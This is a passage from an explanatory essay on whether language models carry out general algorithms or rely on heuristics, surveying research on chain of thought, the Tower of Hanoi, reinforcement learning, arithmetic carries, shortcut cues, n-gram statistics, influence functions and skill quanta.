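These gains come from a proof that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer doesn't store the tape, so to find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up all past moves to get the position, finds the last step when the machine was there, and copies the symbol written at that step.

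Attention computes averages instead of sums, so position 6 might appear as 6/10 after ten steps and as 6/20 after twenty. To make the lookup work, Merrill and Sabharwal pair 6/10 with 1/10 and 6/20 with 1/20, then apply layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length. Both pairs become the same vector, so the query matches the right key.

Their construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought has no length limit. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) cites a proof that two layers are enough to reproduce any circuit of polynomial size, given polynomially many written steps.

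Experiments on small models agree with the theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on four arithmetic problems, three of which require sequential steps. Transformers could compute the correct function for those three only with chain of thought.

These results concern what some setting of the weights could do. They don't show that training finds those weights, and the same architecture can also hold heuristics that write plausible steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta say a central challenge is to connect the formal results to the behaviour of trained models. Writing out the reasoning can also take a lot of computation. A million forward passes for a 1,000-token description of a street network is far more than most users would pay for, and an ordinary program would need only a fraction of a second.

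### How trained models use the text

Some trained models use their own text as working memory. Cabannes and colleagues (2024), as described by Pan and colleagues, found attention heads that attend to the tokens a model has just written and carry the interim result forward. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". Zhang and colleagues (2025) found neurons in later layers that correspond to the separate states of an automaton and update with each written step. The updates remained correct even when some written steps were noisy or missing.

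Other evidence suggests that models don't simply execute the steps they write. Dutta and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 worked toward an answer directly from the question while also following the written procedure, and that the two approaches converged in later layers. Models can also make a mistake in an early written step and still reach the right answer, which suggests that they corrected the mistake internally or never relied on that step.

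Pfau and colleagues (2024) replaced the reasoning with meaningless dots, and their models could still solve some complex tasks. Dots give a model more room to work in parallel, but they don't let it take more steps in sequence. When every written token is a dot, the first layer receives nothing new from the top of the previous pass, and attention passes results only upwards through the same fixed number of layers. Written tokens can lengthen the sequence of steps only if their content depends on an earlier result. Pan and colleagues take the finding to mean that extra tokens help mainly by adding computational depth, which can't be right for dots.

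Pan and colleagues cite a comparison across 20 benchmarks in which chain of thought improved accuracy most in mathematics and symbolic logic, which have definite procedures, and much less elsewhere. Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested models on planning problems that involve rearranging stacks of blocks. Worked examples helped only when they closely resembled the test problems, and the benefit soon disappeared as the test problems became more complex than the examples. A model that had learned the procedure from the examples should have been able to solve larger problems too.

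### Multiplication and familiar sub-steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find out whether models run procedures on multi-step problems. They drew each calculation as a graph, with one node for each intermediate result and arrows to the results that depend on it. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 25 for two five-digit numbers, before any carrying or adding. GPT-4 did worse on problems with deeper graphs.

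Dziri and colleagues then investigated where the correct answers came from. For each intermediate result, they took the part of the graph leading up to it and counted how often the same piece of calculation occurred in the training data. These pieces were significantly more common for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They concluded that models may succeed by matching familiar pieces of a calculation, without a general ability to carry it out. They also argued that small errors at each step compound as problems grow.

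The correlation has other explanations. Familiar sub-steps tend to be easy, since calculations with small numbers or zeros are both common and simple. A model that multiplied by the school method would also depend on stored single-digit products and make more mistakes on those it had seen less often. A model could match familiar sub-steps and still use a general procedure to join them, so the important question is whether it can join them in new ways. The study predates models trained to reason at length, so its results don't show the limits of what those models can do.

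### The Tower of Hanoi

Two years later, Apple researchers tested such reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), using puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. They compared models that write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one.

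The solution is a standard example of recursion. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the other n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2 M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1,

which is 7 for three disks, 127 for seven and 1,023 for ten.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both fell to zero accuracy on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models started well but failed beyond about eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that they broke the rules, repeated earlier positions or produced invalid sequences. The reasoning models also wrote much less on puzzles that were too hard for them than on slightly smaller ones.

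Performance did not recover when the prompt supplied the procedure. This is the most relevant result because the models only had to follow an algorithm, without having to discover it. In its abstract, *The Illusion of Thinking* attributes the results to limits in exact computation and describes the models as failing to use explicit algorithms.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, soon replied that the test confused reasoning with the ability to type out a very long answer. The shortest solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, which is more than many models can write. The reply also objects that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the scoring program counted a model as wrong when it failed to solve them. In a river-crossing puzzle, a boat has to carry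 pairs of people across without leaving anyone in forbidden company.

The second objection settles the question for the items it covers. The first explains the failures on the largest towers, but not why performance collapsed where it did. Nine disks take 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens at the same rate, which is well within these models' limits.

Accumulating errors are a better explanation for part of the decline. A model that had a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would finish 77% of eight-disk towers but only 36% of ten-disk towers and 2% of twelve-disk towers. A steep fall to zero is therefore compatible with a model carrying out a general procedure imperfectly, as with long sums. Accumulating errors don't explain why the models stopped following the procedure and wrote less on the hardest puzzles. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* interprets the results as a sign that models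 have some awareness of their own length limits, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* describes a similar view, that the models recognised they couldn't finish.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a short program that prints the moves, so that a test can separate understanding an algorithm from executing it. That would be useful in practice, but the Tower of Hanoi program appears in many textbooks, so a model could produce it from memory. A model that writes the program has shown that it can state the algorithm, but it would have to list the moves to show whether it can execute the algorithm itself.

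In one example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B attempted the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi without extended reasoning. It made valid moves up to move 22, then placed disk 5 on the smaller disk 3 and continued with invalid moves for another 40 steps. At move 63, its output stated that all the disks had reached the last peg. The shortest solution for seven disks takes 127 moves, and the shortest for six takes 63. The model may have been repeating the pattern of a familiar solution after losing track of the disks, though one example can't establish that.

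### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) produced much of the improvement in reasoning models. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as math exercises. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and training makes it more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct answers.

The program usually checks only the final answer, so this training doesn't directly reward a valid procedure. It also rewards lucky guesses and correct answers that the model didn't reach by the reasoning it wrote out. But guesses rarely succeed on problems with many steps, and a model that checks its work and corrects mistakes will receive more rewards. The training therefore favours reliable execution most strongly on long problems.

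Venhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when* that reinforcement learning teaches a model to make better use of procedures it already has, rather than teaching it new ones. Dalton (2026), summarising their work in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, writes that base models, which have only been trained to predict text, often contain many of the mechanisms found in reasoning models, and that reinforcement learning encourages models to use them more productively. Researchers have also activated this kind of reasoning in base models without the usual training.

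If this is right, a sharp improvement after reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean the model has just acquired an algorithm. But the wording "often contain many" still allows for new mechanisms, and knowing when to carry, check or start again is part of running a procedure reliably.

### Carries before and after reinforcement learning

Dalton studied this question using addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. The first version had been trained on example responses (SFT), the second also on pairs of better and worse responses (DPO), and the final one also on problems with checkable answers. Even the first had been trained well beyond the base model and had seen a lot of mathematics, so the study doesn't directly test Venhoff and colleagues' claim.

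Each version solved sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, once with only the answer and once with step-by-step reasoning. Dalton compared the problems on which a version completed both responses:

| Version | Answer only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| DPO | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Final | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the final version's gain was statistically significant, and it was not significantly larger than the SFT version's. The scores also leave out responses that never finished, which makes the final version look more reliable than it was. It often failed to stop writing, so only 63 of its 128 six-digit problems remained in the comparison.

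Dalton then swapped the reasoning between versions. Each of the three versions answered the same 77 problems when given reasoning written by each version, including itself. All three were more accurate with the final version's reasoning than with either of the others'. Later training had therefore improved the written reasoning, and an earlier version could benefit from it without any change to its weights. But the reasoning may already contain the answer, and Dalton leaves open whether the receiving model calculated from the text, checked it or copied the result.

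Linear probes could read the carries inside the SFT and final versions of the model with similar accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, Dalton tried to swap carries between matched problems. For instance, the units column in 325 + 142 doesn't carry. If a swap made the model act as if the tens column had received a carry, the answer should change from 467 to 477.

One method, which learns which part of an activation to exchange, produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases (1.6%) in the SFT version and 8 of 64 (12.5%) in the final version. Activation patching, which copied whole activations at eight tokens in one layer, produced it in none of 64.

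The failure is weak evidence against an internal carrying procedure. Dalton notes that information about the carry may be spread across the network or stored in a form these methods can't exchange, and that the experiment may have intervened in the wrong places. The model may also not represent a carry as a yes or no. In Qwen3-4B, the carry appeared to vary continuously, and exchanging it as if it were binary might disturb the representation instead of changing it cleanly.

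Dalton also blocked the model's attention to parts of its written reasoning. Hiding the sentence that applied a carry did little more damage than hiding a random passage, perhaps because the preceding sentence still gave the carry. Hiding both sentences disrupted the final version clearly more than hiding a random pair. Hiding both also altered other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry can't explain all the damage. Still, the model appears to depend on intermediate results it has written. Similar tests on subtraction showed a weaker pattern for borrowing.

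Changing the answer format gave more direct evidence that the models weren't using column addition. Dalton asked for the answer's digits in reverse order, starting with the units. Column addition produces the digits in that order, so this format should be no harder for a model that uses it. But accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% for the final version and from 81.6% to 22.7% for the SFT version. The two conditions used different sums, but that is unlikely to explain such large drops.

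Accuracy on different kinds of sum supports the same conclusion. All three versions did best on sums in which a carry passed through every column, with accuracy of at least 96.8%. They did worst, at 66% to 74%, on sums whose digits suggested carries without forming a long chain. Neither kind should be much harder for a procedure that adds column by column. The sums with long chains include some with a conspicuous pattern, such as 9,999 + 1, which was also the only four-digit test sum that Dalton found in the published post-training data. Written reasoning had made the final version more accurate but had not given it a procedure that works equally well however the sum looks.

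### Hiding irrelevant context

A written chain of thought also exposes a model to new shortcuts, because every earlier token remains visible. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hiding text that the current sub-problem doesn't need helps a model learn a better rule.

A recursive model opens a fresh context for each sub-problem, solves it there and returns only the answer. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) with all arithmetic modulo 10, it computes double(2) = 4 in one context, square(4) = 6 (the last digit of 16) in a second, and 6 + 1 = 7 in a third. The context that squares 4 contains neither the addition nor the working that produced the 4. In ordinary chain of thought, the same steps form one continuous text, all of which is in the model's context.

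Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits all the training data and is shorter to describe than the intended rule. Suppose a model must recognise strings of zeros followed by equally many ones, and its training examples have at most four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, and a list of those two strings may be shorter to describe than a rule for counting. A learner that prefers shorter rules will then choose the list and wrongly reject 000111. The full text of a calculation allows many more such shortcuts, such as copying a number that happened to equal the answer throughout training.

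They prove that an ordinary model can imitate the recursive one with a small, fixed number of extra layers and only a constant factor more parameters. The ordinary model can therefore learn the right rule, but it may learn a simpler, wrong one instead.

To test this, they trained six-layer transformers of both kinds on the same calculations. On new expressions like those in training, the recursive model needed somewhat fewer examples, but the ordinary model caught up. The difference appeared on calculations longer than the training limit of 595 tokens:

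| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible digits, guessing would score about 10%. But these results don't show that the ordinary model had learned a shortcut, because it had to work with texts longer than any it had trained on, while most of the recursive model's separate contexts were within the training length. Extra length alone often makes transformers fail, and the recursive model's accuracy also fell when its individual contexts were longer than in training.

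A second experiment is more convincing. Yang and colleagues planted six cues that matched the answer in training but not in the test. In one case, an earlier result in the text always equalled the final answer during training. When this cue was broken, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it gave the earlier result as its answer 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to the cue when it wrote the answer, scored 87.3%. In another case, the cue was whether the answer stood at an odd or even position in the text. The ordinary model followed it 90.3% of the time, while the recursive model scored 99.7%.

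The experiment shows that a model can rely on a shortcut even when its scores are perfect and its chain of thought looks correct. It doesn't show how often this happens in large models, because the researchers planted the cues and trained small networks on artificial expressions. Varied training text would break many such correlations. The researchers' guarantee for the recursive design covers only sub-problems that appeared in training, so a model could still store the answer to each one.

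The design depends on dividing the problem correctly, and in these experiments the training data already marked where each sub-problem began and ended. Everyday tasks rarely come with such marks. For example, if a model leaves out the purpose of a trip to the car wash when it sets up a sub-problem, the sub-problem will lack the one fact needed to solve it.

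## Can the share of competence that rests on heuristics be measured?

Most studies of what language models do internally cover only one or a few tasks, and their results don't add up to a total. To measure what share of a model's competence rests on heuristics, researchers would need a way to recognise a heuristic, a unit to count, and a fair sample of everything the model does. Several published figures could be mistaken for this share, but each measures something narrower, in most cases stored text or simple word statistics.

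### Rules that match a model's next word

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next token by looking up the last few tokens in its training text and counting what came next, so it is a very pure example of a heuristic. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how often rules of this kind make the same prediction as a transformer.

The 378 rules use up to seven preceding tokens. Each rule keeps some tokens, drops some and treats some as wildcards that match any token. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly those words in the training text, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". For every token, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, then checked whether the rule and the transformer gave the highest probability to the same token.

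The rules predicted the same next token as a small transformer trained on simple children's stories 79% of the time, and the same as a larger one trained on Wikipedia 68% of the time. The transformers predicted the actual next token less often, 70% and 55% of the time. In one story, the transformer predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", but the actual word was "climb". A rule that matched a full stop, any word, and "loved to" also predicted "play".

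These percentages favor the rules, because Nguyen chose the best of 378 after seeing the transformer's prediction. A single rule fixed in advance agreed with the transformers on only 57% and 44% of tokens. That rule uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training text. Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because it doesn't predict which rule will fit a given context. Much of a transformer's skill may lie in choosing the right rule for each context.

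The match is also looser than agreement on the top choice suggests. On the children's stories, the average distance between the best rule's probabilities and the transformer's was 0.27, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On average, about a quarter of the rule's probability would have to move to other tokens to match the transformer's.

The figure also did not change as models improved. When Nguyen trained transformers of three sizes on the stories, accuracy in predicting the actual next token rose with size from 63% to 67%, but agreement with the rules stayed at 78%. If the larger models found better methods, this measure did not detect them.

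Matching predictions also don't show that the rules and the transformer use the same method. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) similarly notes that a transformer's ability to represent n-gram statistics does not show that it relies on them. It also finds that transformers learn n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities less well than simple counting methods do, which is evidence against the idea that transformers work mainly by counting.

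### How far performance follows the training data

If a model answers from memory, it should be more confident of answers that its training text often links to the question. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tested this on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. They paired phrases from questions with related phrases from the answers, such as a phrase and its translation, and counted how many training documents contained both. The estimated probability of an answer phrase y given a question phrase x is

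P(y | x) = documents containing both x and y ÷ occurrences of x.

They then ranked the pairs by this estimate and by the model's probability for the answer phrase, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It was strongest for trivia questions, at a little over 0.35. It was weaker for MMLU, a set of exam questions, where it was higher for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions. It was not statistically significant for translation or for the school word problems in GSM8K. As model size increased, the correlation rose for trivia and fell for MMLU, and the models produced more translated phrase pairs that appear nowhere in the training data.

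With a correlation of 0.35, the data ranking accounts for about 12% of the variation in the model's ranking, because the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation (0.35² ≈ 0.12). This does not mean that the model memorised 12% of its answers.

For word problems, the absence of a link between performance and the training data is weak evidence about how models solve them, because the Pythia models got fewer than 5% right. The translation result is more informative. Translation quality rose with the number of relevant phrase pairs in the training data, but the model's confidence in particular phrases did not follow their frequency. Wang and colleagues conclude that relevant data improved a general skill, perhaps one that transfers between languages.

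They also tried to change the balance through the prompt, by having GPT-4o rewrite the instructions to resemble the training data more or less closely. On trivia, the more similar version did better for every model they tested, by 29% to 10% in the most extreme case. On word problems, the less similar version did slightly better, by at most 1.6 percentage points. They used one optimised prompt of each type per task, so the wording itself could account for a difference that small.

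### Answers and procedures in the training data

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined more directly how models reach their answers. They estimated which training documents made a model's response more likely, then checked whether those documents contained the answer or showed how to work it out.

The direct way to find out would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the two, which is far too expensive. They used an approximation called an influence function:

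influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, L is the training loss, H describes the curvature of that loss, and f measures how likely the model is to give its response. The term −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would shift if training put slightly more emphasis on document x. Multiplying this term by ∇f estimates the resulting change in the response's likelihood.

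Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, and the researchers ranked 5 million sampled training documents by their influence on each response. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving simple equations, and the models wrote out their steps.

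They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| Model | Factual answer found | Reasoning answer found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% of questions | 7.4% of questions |
| 35 billion weights | 30% of questions | 0% of questions |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find answers to individual steps in the sample, in documents outside the top 500. The influential documents more often demonstrated a method. For the slope questions, the top 100 included an explanation or code for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not show this pattern.

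Ruis and colleagues raise an alternative interpretation of their results, that the models might depend on rare documents missing from the sample. The sample contained 2.5 billion tokens, only part of the training data. They consider this interpretation unlikely because the influential documents were so clearly relevant, and because models should hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. They also chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time, which excludes the tasks where reasoning is least reliable, and they did not examine the fine-tuning data.

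This is good evidence that the models did not retrieve these answers, but much weaker evidence that they used a general algorithm. A web page that works through (y₂ − y₁) ÷ (x₂ − x₁) could teach a model the formula, and it could also strengthen many small rules about digits and sizes that help with the subtraction. Either way, the page would influence the model's answers to slope questions with different numbers. The method can distinguish retrieval from other mechanisms, but the dispute over heuristics is mostly about which of those other mechanisms models use.

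### What each percentage is a percentage of

The figures don't share a denominator, so nobody can average them or subtract one from another:

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | 79% and 68% | Tokens on which a transformer's top choice matches that of the closest of 378 rules |
| Wang and colleagues | About 0.35 at most | Correlation between phrase counts and a model's confidence |
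| Ruis and colleagues | 0% to 55% | Questions whose answer appears in the 500 most influential documents |
| *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* | 91% | Important neurons in Llama3-8B that match at least one readable rule |

Counting tokens rather than correct answers can by itself reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model writes a 500-token solution to a physics problem. Of these tokens, 480 are ordinary phrases and notation that could be predicted by n-gram rules, which use only the few preceding tokens. The other 20 are intermediate results that the model has to calculate. The rules would account for 96% of the tokens but could not produce a correct answer, because the answer depends on all 20 results.

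The choice of tasks matters just as much. The same model can recall a capital city, apply range rules to a sum and copy an unfamiliar name with an induction head. An overall share would depend on how often each kind of task occurs, which differs between a programmer and someone who wants trivia answers. It would also depend on the level of description, because a neuron can look like a last-digit rule when examined alone and like part of a trigonometric calculation when examined with others.

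Researchers can measure this share when they know which shortcut they are looking for. When Yang and colleagues broke a cue they had planted in the training data, their ordinary model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7%, so 93 percentage points of its accuracy depended on that cue. The figure is precise because it refers to one cue, one task and one set of test problems, but nobody has a list of all the cues in ordinary text.

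### Counting skills instead of answers

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests another unit of measurement. To explain why models improve with size, it proposes that a model's ability consists of many separate pieces, called quanta. Each quantum is a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill that the model has either learned or not. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful first.

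The theory assumes that the k-th most common quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive number. If each quantum lowers the model's loss (its average prediction error) by the same amount whenever it applies, the loss after learning the first n quanta is

L(n) ≈ L_∞ + constant × n^−α,

where L_∞ is the loss that would remain after learning all of them. This reproduces a well-known pattern, in which loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and loss falls with size at the same exponent, α. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083, so doubling the size lowers the loss by about 6%.

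The theory predicts a smaller exponent for data, α/(α + 1). If a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each quantum, then learning twice as many quanta takes 2^(α+1) times as much data, because the additional quanta occur less often.

Michaud and colleagues checked that the mechanism can work by training small networks on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether a different set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks followed the assumed frequencies, with α = 0.4. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest. Their average loss still fell smoothly, so a smooth loss curve is compatible with skills that appear all at once.

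Real language models fit the theory less neatly. The loss on some tokens drops suddenly at a certain model size, but on most tokens it falls at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues take this to mean that most predictions draw on several quanta whose benefits add up. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps, and proposes other models of how skills depend on one another.

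The artificial problem shows how much the measured share of heuristics can depend on whether one counts skills or their uses. The ten most common of its 500 subtasks make up nearly three quarters of the examples. If a network used heuristics for those ten and exact algorithms for the other 490, heuristics would account for 2% of its skills but nearly three quarters of their uses.

The skills that the theory calls quanta can be algorithms or stored facts, so the smooth improvement of larger models isn't evidence that they are learning more heuristics. Michaud and colleagues also developed a way to group a model's predictions into skills automatically, and tentatively found that the groups' frequencies roughly follow the pattern the theory predicts. Researchers could count the skills identified this way, but they would still have to study the model's internals to see how each one works.

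### Gaps in the view from inside

Researchers can explain only part of what a model does, and the unexplained part limits any estimate. Suppose they can explain a fraction f of the prompts they try, and a share s of those turn out to rest on heuristics. The share for all prompts lies between

f × s and f × s + (1 − f).

If researchers can explain half the prompts and three quarters of those rest on heuristics, the overall share could be anywhere from 38% to 88%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the prompts they can't explain, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce it. The poems in which Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs revealed no planned rhyme are examples of such prompts.

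Even a published explanation may be incomplete. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on that part of the network and not on the rest, and whether the circuit contains any unnecessary components. Of the six circuits tested, all from earlier research, those built into a model by hand matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. If a circuit leaves out part of the mechanism or includes components that do nothing, the share of its neurons that look like heuristics is weak evidence of how the model performs the task.

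The tasks that researchers choose also bias estimates of this share. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a blog post that defends the importance of heuristics, concedes that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex data structures, so researchers will find more of them. Task choice can also bias estimates toward general algorithms. Modular addition became a standard subject partly because it has a short, exact solution that people can recognise, and few everyday tasks have one. Neither the tasks where researchers find heuristics nor those where they find exact algorithms are a fair sample of what people ask language models to do.

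Researchers also decide what counts as a match. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a stricter threshold for matching a rule would lower the 91% figure, and a longer list of permitted rules would raise it. These problems may get worse with larger models. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand could widen as models scale.

### When everything counts as a heuristic

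Some people think the share is 100%. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data, such as a lookup or an if-then rule. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. On this view, a model generalises by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training, and even planning consists of heuristics. The post also claims, less confidently, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them would be enough to reach human-level AI and beyond.

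On a related view, a language model is an enormous lookup table that stores short computational circuits instead of answers. A fast, shallow process selects the circuits that suit the current text, and chain of thought links them in sequence. This would explain why a model stuck on a problem often tries one standard approach after another instead of using the details of its last failure to devise a new one.

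Both pictures run into the same objection, which is that enough simple parts can implement any program. A computer adds binary numbers with a small component called a full adder, which takes one digit from each number and a carry:

| Ones among the three inputs | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

If a network learned this table, the table would count as a heuristic under the post's definition. If 64 copies are connected so that each passes its carry to the next, they correctly add any two numbers of up to 64 binary digits, which makes the whole circuit an algorithm by any ordinary standard. The circuit could therefore be described as "100% heuristics" at the level of its parts, which are all lookups, or "0% heuristics" at the level of the whole, which is fully general.

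Depth doesn't separate heuristics from general algorithms either. The Clock algorithm adds every pair of numbers in its domain correctly, yet it fits in a one-layer transformer. A bag of heuristics, in the sense used for Llama's arithmetic, has no fixed order of steps. Once one rule's output becomes another's input, the order matters, and the result is closer to a program than to a bag of heuristics.

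The post accepts that some versions of its hypothesis are unfalsifiable, because an unlimited supply of combined heuristics could reproduce any behaviour. It places more emphasis on the claim that people could understand a model's behaviour as a combination of heuristics, perhaps with AI helping to sort through the thousand to a million that it guesses each forward pass might use. That claim is easier to test, but it doesn't follow from the behaviour being made up of heuristics, just as a processor with billions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is simple.

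The hypothesis would be stronger if it limited how the parts could combine. For instance, it could require that each rule depend on only a few others, or that a model use each rule in only a few kinds of context. Researchers could then look for exceptions. The post also allows several explanations of the same forward pass, if each is faithful, complete, minimal and comprehensible. That may be sensible for understanding a model, but it rules out a unique count of heuristics, because two acceptable explanations could divide the same computation into different numbers of them.

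### A profile for each task

Beckmann and Queloz keep the distinction that the all-heuristics view gives up. They describe three levels of understanding that a model's mechanisms might support. At the first, different ways of referring to one thing activate the same feature, as with the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. At the second, the model links features into facts and tracks changes in the world. At the third, it replaces a collection of facts with a compact principle that connects them, as a network does when it groks modular addition.

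A model can use mechanisms from several levels at once, so a profile across levels, which can differ from task to task, describes its competence better than a single percentage. A model that reaches the second level may still use heuristics, as Othello-GPT's local rules for tracking the board suggest.

Researchers can already fill in parts of such a profile. For addition in Llama3-8B, they have measured how far accuracy falls on average when they remove one type of heuristic. To calculate a share for a whole model from such results, they would have to draw tasks at random from real use, fix their definition of a heuristic in advance, and count the tasks they could not explain.

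## Does reliance on heuristics imply that a much more efficient design exists?

Nobody knows what share of a model's competence rests on heuristics, but some people think that heuristics already show present models to be far less efficient than they could be. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models get their abilities from many narrow rules.
2. General procedures could do the same work with fewer weights and less training data.
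3. Some design that developers could train would find those procedures.
4. Present models are therefore far from the limit of what their data and compute allow.

The conclusion that a much more efficient design exists follows if the premises hold for most of what models do. But only one of three people who have argued for it bases the argument on heuristics.

### Three routes to the same conclusion

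*Transformer language models are doing something more general* (Numendil, 2022), a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, starts from nearly the opposite observation. Several papers had found that transformers trained on ordinary text did unexpectedly well on unrelated tasks, such as learning to act from recordings of behaviour, with little or no further training. Numendil infers that all well-trained transformers end up in the same small region of possible weights, and that most of training goes into getting there. If so, today's models contain "a sparser, far more efficient architecture trying to get out". The post adds that children learn language without terabytes of text, and that the human genome is too small to hold complex built-in knowledge.

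The transfer results are weaker support than they seem. Developers can already start from the common region by fine-tuning a pretrained model, so the question is whether there is a more efficient way to reach it the first time. One commenter also pointed out that there may be several efficient architectures, and that the brain's doesn't have to resemble the one inside a language model.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a largely uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one algorithm, although evolution can't have prepared it for any of them. In his view, language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, and developers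 make up for the missing core with ever more compute and engineering.

The argument from heuristics comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Gwern argues that training settles on the nearest solution that predicts well, which consists of memorised text and statistical shortcuts. This solution is useful but doesn't generalise far, because it isn't the underlying algorithm. Gwern blames the way developers train models more than the architecture.

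So one of the three infers that a better design exists from models' generality, and another from the limits of that generality. All three compare models with people, and most of the argument's force comes from that comparison.

### Which skills a procedure could replace

The first premise, that models rely on heuristics, is true of some skills. It describes Llama 3's arithmetic much better than it describes Claude 3.5 Haiku's inference from Dallas to Texas to the state's capital, Austin.

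The way developers buy training data is further evidence for it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes job advertisements for specialists who will convert old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

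Developers buy training data for individual office skills, which they would have less reason to do if models readily learned general ones. But the purchases don't show that each skill has its own mechanism, because developers might also buy the data to make an existing general skill more reliable or to teach the model what a particular profession expects.

The second premise is true of addition but not of stored facts. Suppose that a fraction q of a model's weights stores particulars that no procedure could derive, and that a better design shrinks the rest by a factor r. The whole model then shrinks by a factor of

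1 / (q + (1 − q)/r).

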